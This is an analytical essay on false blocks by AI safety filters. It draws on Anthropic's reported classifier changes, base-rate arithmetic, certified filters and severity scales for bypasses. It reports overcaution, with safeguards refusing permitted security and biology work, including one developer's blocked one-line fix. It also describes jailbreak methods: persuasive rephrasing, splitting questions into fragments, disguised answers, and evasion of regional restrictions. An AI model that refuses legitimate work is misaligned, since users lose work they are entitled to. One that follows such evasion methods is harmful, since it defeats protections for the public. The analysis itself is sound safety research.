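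Anthropic also used a two-stage filter in Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a probe checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a second model, and that cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent than on Fable 5. The filter also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user did not write can trigger a fallback.

The next reduction came in November with Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If these were the only two kinds, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Anthropic considered the new safeguards as robust as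 the old ones.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launched | Triggers in under 5% of sessions | Sessions with any trigger, correct or false |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More false blocks in coding, no figure | – |
| August 7 | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Biology-related fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
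| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | All blocks in early testing |

If the successive cuts multiply, biology blocks in November were at 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of their level at launch, and cybersecurity blocks were at 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of their level before Fable 5.1. The cybersecurity baseline probably includes the extra false blocks Anthropic added in July, so the improvement since the June launch may be smaller. Both results are approximate because Anthropic measured the cuts in different ways and on different products.

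### Verification for security work

A filter often cannot distinguish a legitimate request from a harmful one because the difference is not in the text. Someone testing their own website for weaknesses may write exactly what an intruder would. Astrée's users had a similar problem with the eight-position switch.

Anthropic gets the missing facts by checking who its users are. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Like Facebook's decision to send uncertain security alarms to specialists, this spares some people false blocks without loosening the filter for everyone. However, applicants have to do some of the work.

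Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes the terms of the cybersecurity program. Individuals need a paid account and an official photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. They can apply only for the lowest of three access levels, and Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Organizations that want to simulate attacks may wait up to two weeks. Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, which is awkward when the data describes weaknesses in their own product.

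### One developer's switch to an open-weight model

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, November 19, 2026) describes such a case. A developer asked Claude Code to look for simple security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. He knew about the verification program but objected to the ID check, the wait, the data retention and the possibility of rejection. He switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It confirmed the problem, helped fix it and verified the result.

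This is one person's account, and the post does not name the Claude model involved. Cornelißen gives the same caution but notes that the post received over 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News. Those votes suggest that other people shared the frustration, but they do not measure how many had stopped using Claude. The developer describes changing models for this task, not closing his account.

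According to Cornelißen, Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on systems the user owns or operates, and ordinary work such as fixing known problems is not supposed to require verification. This was probably a false block under the company's own rules.

The case also shows how AI filters differ from the analyzers at Google and Facebook, where a programmer who ignores a warning only goes without the tool's help. A user whose request Claude blocks can take it to a model with no filter, where Anthropic can neither prevent misuse nor see what the user does. Attackers can switch just as easily, so the filter may drive away legitimate users through false blocks without stopping determined criminals.

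### Holding back new models

In late November, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced steps to slow the company's development of AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers the delay in training the next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development but argues that developers need to slow down enough to build it safely.

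In the introduction, Amodei discusses safeguards in relation to misuse, arguing that whether someone can use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

A developer can also release a model sooner if it accepts more false blocks. In June, Anthropic avoided a delay by releasing Fable 5 with a filter so broad that it blocked almost all of biology. A developer unwilling to impose that many false blocks has to wait for a more accurate filter.

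## What limits on false blocks the cases suggest for certified filters

Coverity's makers and Google set limits of 30%, 20% or 10% on the share of warnings that could be false. Anthropic's figures give the share of requests that a filter blocks. To apply the software limits to a filter, we have to convert one measure into the other, and the result depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are.

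### Converting the software limits

Let p be the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), t the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f the false-block rate. The share of blocks that are false is then

f(1 − p) ÷ (f(1 − p) + tp)

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 95% of those. In a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones. If f is 0.05%, it also blocks about 500 harmless requests, so about 84% of its 595 blocks are false.

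Coverity's 30% limit would allow only about 41 false blocks alongside the 95 correct ones, a false-block rate of about 0.004%. Google's 10% limit would allow about 11, or 0.001%. A false-block rate of 0.05% is nearly 50 times what Google's limit would allow.

The base rate of one in 10,000 is only an assumption. The table shows how the results change with it, still with 95% detection.

| Harmful requests | f needed for a 10% share | f needed for a 30% share | Share of blocks that are false at f = 0.05% |
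|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.11% | 0.41% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.041% | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011% | 0.0041% | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00011% | 0.00041% | 98% |

The same filter could easily meet Google's limit on one service and miss it by a factor of several hundred on another. A provider also can't look up its base rate of harmful requests, because it can count only the ones it catches, and that count depends on what it treats as harmful. Requests for help with biological weapons are presumably much rarer than requests for help with hacking.

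In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the same formula to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The example was a site with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one record in 100,000 would raise about 10 false alarms a day, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. That share would fall to 58% if the detector caught only 70% of the intruders' records, and to 2% if it caught them all but wrongly flagged one record in 1,000.

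Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector far more than the detection rate does. Citing research on power stations and other industrial plants, Axelsson also suggested that most operators will have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. That threshold is probably too strict as a general rule. Tencent's developers worked through a list of alarms of which 76% were false, although they had no choice.

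Published tests of AI filters often assume much higher base rates. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter in English and Ukrainian, calculates precision for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) examined how well language models detect hidden intentions, such as political slant, in other models' output. It found that the detectors' high precision came from test material with many bad cases, and that precision collapsed when only 5% of cases were bad.

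The HERALD filter from *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* wrongly flags about 1.2% of harmless prompts. If it caught 95% of harmful ones, 19% of its flags would be false when 5% of prompts are harmful, and 99% would be false when one in 10,000 is.

Very low rates are also hard to demonstrate. A filter that blocks none of 300 harmless test prompts could still have a false-block rate of about 1%. A tester would need about 300,000 harmless prompts with no false blocks to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%. The 2023 tests of erase-and-check with its small trained classifier used 120 harmless prompts. *SITO* allows for this uncertainty by calculating its conservative precision figures from the pessimistic end of each confidence interval.

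### Counting false blocks per person

The share of false alarms matters to developers because they see both true and false warnings. For someone who uses an AI system only for harmless purposes, every block is false, whatever the share is across all users. If most attackers left the service and p fell from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, the share of false blocks would rise from 84% to 98%, but this person would be blocked just as often.

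A harmless user notices the number of false blocks, which is f multiplied by the number of requests. Someone who makes 50 requests on each of 250 working days makes 12,500 a year, and would get about 6 false blocks a year at f = 0.05% and about 48 at 0.38%. Google's limit would require f = 0.001%, or one false block every eight years, which is probably far stricter than most people would insist on.

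The estimate of 48 extra refusals a year may be too high. Anthropic measured the 0.38% rate per conversation, so a person who makes ten requests in each conversation would get about five extra refusals a year. Cunningham and colleagues also report that a version of the older filters refused 0.073% of production traffic, or about 9 requests in 12,500.

Filters check software agents more often than they check people, because one task can involve hundreds of checks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor's false alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence of steps triggers an alarm at any point. If a filter wrongly stops 0.05% of steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 39% of harmless jobs that take 1,000 steps. A stricter threshold never lowers the false alarm risk, so an operator can decide what risk is acceptable for a whole job and set the threshold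 to match.

A low average f can also hide a much higher rate for some users. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% with its safeguards on. If a filter with an average f of 0.05% made all its mistakes on 1% of users, the rate for those users would be 5%. Each of them, making 12,500 requests a year, would meet 625 false blocks, or two or three every working day. A limit on f should therefore apply to each large group of users, such as biologists or security testers, as well as to all users together.

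The share of blocks that are false still matters to people who handle the flags. Reviewers of flagged requests see true and false flags together, as developers do with analyzer alarms. If a provider closed an account after every block, the same share of closures would punish the wrong person, about five in six at the assumed base rate and f = 0.05%.

### Limits that depend on what a flag does

People in the software cases accepted more false alarms when each one disrupted their work less. Google allowed no false alarms from checks that stop a build and up to 10% from comments that programmers can ignore, and Facebook sent its less reliable security alarms to specialists. The table below applies the same ordering to filters. Its ceilings are inferences based on guesses about how many interruptions a person who makes 12,500 requests a year would tolerate, which none of the cases measured.

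| What happens to a flagged request | Assumed tolerance | Resulting ceiling on false flags |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses it, with no appeal or substitute | One a year | About 0.01% |
| A weaker model answers, and the user receives a notice | One a month | About 0.1% |
| The user sees a warning and can dismiss it | One a week | About 0.4% |
| A second automatic check examines it | The user notices nothing | Several percent, depending on computing costs |

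Even the strictest ceiling may be too loose for an AI system that acts in the physical world, where a false block can itself be dangerous. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems in critical uses should come with proofs or probabilistic bounds on the harm they can do. They note that disabling a self-driving car's controller on the road would be unsafe even if something seemed wrong, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe state.

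When safeguards block a chatbot from handling a task, a weaker model can take over. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and 17.6% of the tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 ended in a pass. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Refusing those tasks outright would have lowered the combined rate to about 19.3%. If Fable 5 would have done equally well on the diverted tasks, the fallback reduced the loss from the safeguards from 3.5 percentage points to 0.8.

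A warning that users can dismiss is useful against accidents, such as telling an agent to delete the wrong folder, but does little against deliberate misuse, because an attacker will dismiss it. For misuse, delaying the decision until there is more evidence is a more promising compromise. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such waiting-time policies for computer break-ins, since acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

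A filter can raise by far the most false flags when a second check reviews what it flags. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so more than 99% of the flagged exchanges went through. A person making 12,500 requests a year would trigger the first stage almost 700 times without noticing.

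The second check has to be automatic at this scale. If a service received a million requests a day and human reviewers spent 10 minutes on each flagged one, as Tencent's developers did on each alarm, a flag rate of 5.5% would require more than 9,000 hours of work a day. Reviewing only the 595 final blocks from the earlier example would take about 99 hours, a full day's work for about a dozen people.

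Today's certified filters fit only the last row of the table. In the 2023 tests, erase-and-check wrongly blocked up to 1.7% of short, plainly harmless prompts, which would mean about 200 false blocks a year for our user. At that rate, it could serve as a first stage that flags requests and leaves the final decision to a better classifier. But the certificate would then guarantee only that an attacked request reaches the second classifier. An attacker who fooled that classifier would still get an answer, just as a language model that screens a sound analyzer's alarms can discard a real error. To keep the guarantee for the whole system, the designer would have to certify the second stage too.

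### Whether grave harm justifies almost any rate

A few hundred false blocks a year may seem trivial next to a biological weapon, and a comparison of expected harms can support this view. Suppose a filter screens a billion requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests, it misses 5,000. A stricter setting that catches 99% but raises the false-block rate f from 0.05% to 0.5% would stop 4,000 more harmful requests and block about 4.5 million more harmless ones, or about 1,125 for each additional catch. The stricter setting is worthwhile if the average harmful request does more than 1,125 times as much damage as a false block. Help with a spam message might not reach that ratio, but help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people would far exceed it.

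Taken further, this reasoning can justify blocking everything. If one request in a billion led to $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $10 per request. If losing an answer cost the average user $1, blocking every request would be better than allowing them all. That may be a good reason not to release a model, but it is little help in working out how to filter one that a company has decided to release.

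Anthropic relied partly on the argument from grave harm when it blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch. Its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Biologists lost little compared with a delayed launch, because they could still use the older model, and users in other fields gained a better one. These facts are a strong argument for accepting a very high false-block rate, but only until the developer has a more accurate filter to deploy.

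The calculation so far assumes that operators keep the filter. Suppose instead that each operator of an AI system can decide whether to use one. Filter A catches 95% of harmful requests, but it blocks so many harmless ones that half the operators remove it. Filter B catches only 80%, and 95% of operators keep it. If harmful requests are spread evenly among operators, A stops 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5% of them and B stops 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. A would stop more than B only if more than 80% of operators kept it.

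These retention figures are invented, and none of the cases shows how retention falls as false blocks rise. The calculation also assumes that harmful requests are spread evenly across operators, which is doubtful. If attackers look for operators without a filter, even the 5% who removed filter B could receive most of the harmful requests, and both filters would protect much less than calculated.

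The strength of this reply depends on who can remove the filter. It is strongest for models that anyone can download, and for companies that buy a filter and can stop using it. It is weaker for a company like Anthropic, which runs both the model and the filter. Its users can leave, but they can't take the model with them, so leaving gives them a dangerous capability only if another available model has it. While a developer's model is well ahead of the rest in biology, for example, the developer can block a great deal of biology without weakening the protection. Once a comparable model without a filter is available, the blocks still hinder harmless users but protect much less.

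Even a company in full control of its filter has reasons to reduce false blocks. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the problem as a "safety tax", meaning that people have an incentive to disregard an expensive safety measure. They argue that formal guarantees could reduce the tax over time, because developers would do most of the work of writing specifications and building verification tools once and then reuse them for each new system. The burden of false blocks, however, recurs each time the filter misjudges a harmless request, and this reuse would not reduce it.

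A better classifier can reduce false blocks even as the model it guards becomes more dangerous. According to its technical report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable at cybersecurity. The updated safeguards still caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

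### Conservative checks and the problem of intent

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach to AI safety that resembles Airbus's use of Astrée. It has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification. They want the world model to over-approximate the system's possible effects where feasible. They also discuss "conservative" safety conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Any such condition will reject some safe behavior, and they don't say how much would be acceptable.

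Their treatment of human behavior shows why there could be many false blocks. Because people are too complex to model both accurately and understandably, they suggest that the world model could include a set of possible behaviors for each person, and that the verifier should check safety for every behavior in the set. This is sound for the same reason that an interval analysis is sound. But suppose someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The people who might ask include a few who would mix them on purpose, so a verifier that must allow for all of them would reject the answer, even though nearly everyone who asks wants to avoid an accident. Bosch's researchers had the same difficulty when they analyzed a software module without knowing how the rest of the system would use it.

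One objection to this approach is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the strength of the guarantee reflects how reliable the model is. Including uncertainty can preserve the guarantee, but it makes false blocks more likely. The less information the model contains about a person or situation, the more possibilities the verifier has to allow for, and the more harmless actions it cannot clear.

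A filter often doesn't know the user's intent, which is much harder to establish than the hardware ranges that Airbus gave Astrée. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. And the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A request for help with either task could come from a drug developer or a poisoner.

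Engineers can also settle, at least in principle, whether a division by zero is possible, but people disagree about what counts as harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague concept with disputed borderline cases. This makes f partly a matter of policy. When Anthropic decided in September 2026 to let Fable users search for software vulnerabilities, a block that had been correct became a false block for the same request. Google's limits at least rested on the reactions of the developers who received the warnings, whereas a provider that counts false blocks according to its own policy can lower the count by forbidding more.

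### Narrow tasks and open-ended text

Astrée reached zero false alarms on one family of programs, and some AI tasks may be narrow enough for the same approach. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. They also describe an AI system that would check whether the risk from each requested sequence stays below a conservative bound. Such a filter would examine a sequence written in four letters instead of a conversation, and it would act when someone orders the physical product. A person who had disguised a request to a chatbot would still have to order the right sequence. The filter's designers would still need to know which sequences are dangerous, and some harmless research uses dangerous ones.

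*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* offers some evidence that filters raise fewer false alarms on narrow material. HERALD wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of the general instructions in Alpaca, but none of the programming and school mathematics prompts it was tested on. An operator whose system only writes code or solves equations could therefore set a much stricter limit on false blocks than the operator of a general assistant.

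Refining a general-purpose filter may change which harmless requests it blocks without reducing how many. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared monitors that read a language model's internal activity with the model's own refusals, at the same false-alarm rate. Some monitors were less likely to flag harmless prompts for containing alarming words, but more likely to flag those written in the style of a jailbreak. The total number of false alarms did not fall, unlike when Astrée's developers improved their analyzer.

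### Attackers who respond to the filter

People who want a harmful answer will rephrase their request until the filter passes it, whereas flight-control software does not change to fool Astrée. The detection rate t in the formula is therefore not fixed. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, models refused 65% of superficially reworded harmful requests, but only 5% of those that came with persuasive arguments. If t fell from 95% to 5% in the earlier example, the filter would block as many harmless requests as before but catch only 5 harmful requests per million instead of 95, and the share of blocks that are false would rise from 84% to 99%.

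A certificate is most valuable here because it guarantees a minimum t against any attack of the stated kind. But raising that minimum usually means more false blocks, and attackers can switch to a kind of change that the certificate does not cover. A small certified range with a high f would therefore be a poor tradeoff. This is another reason to hold certified filters to the same limits on false blocks as other filters, even though they come with a proof.

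The operator of an uncertified filter may respond to a newly discovered attack by blocking more, as Anthropic did before Fable 5 returned in July 2026. If an operator does this after every bypass and never refines the filter, f can only rise.

One remedy is to match the response to the severity of the bypass. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would score low on the first criterion and would hardly have justified a classifier that interrupts ordinary programming.

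If an operator exempts trusted users from the filter, attackers can try to pass as trusted users. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports at least five cases in which suspected malicious users got around Claude's regional restrictions. An operator who relies on exemptions needs identity checks that are harder to evade than those restrictions.

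Disguising a request can also make the answer worse, which is a reason to tolerate some misses. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split a question into fragments and told the model to disguise its answer. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without the attacks, but only 49% with one and 32% with the other. They warn that attackers may find disguises that do less damage. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system, which took 30 hours to discover. A division by zero that an analyzer misses is just as harmful as one it would have caught, but a harmful request that gets past a filter may produce a worse answer after days of work. An operator can take this into account when deciding how many harmless requests to block for a slightly higher detection rate.
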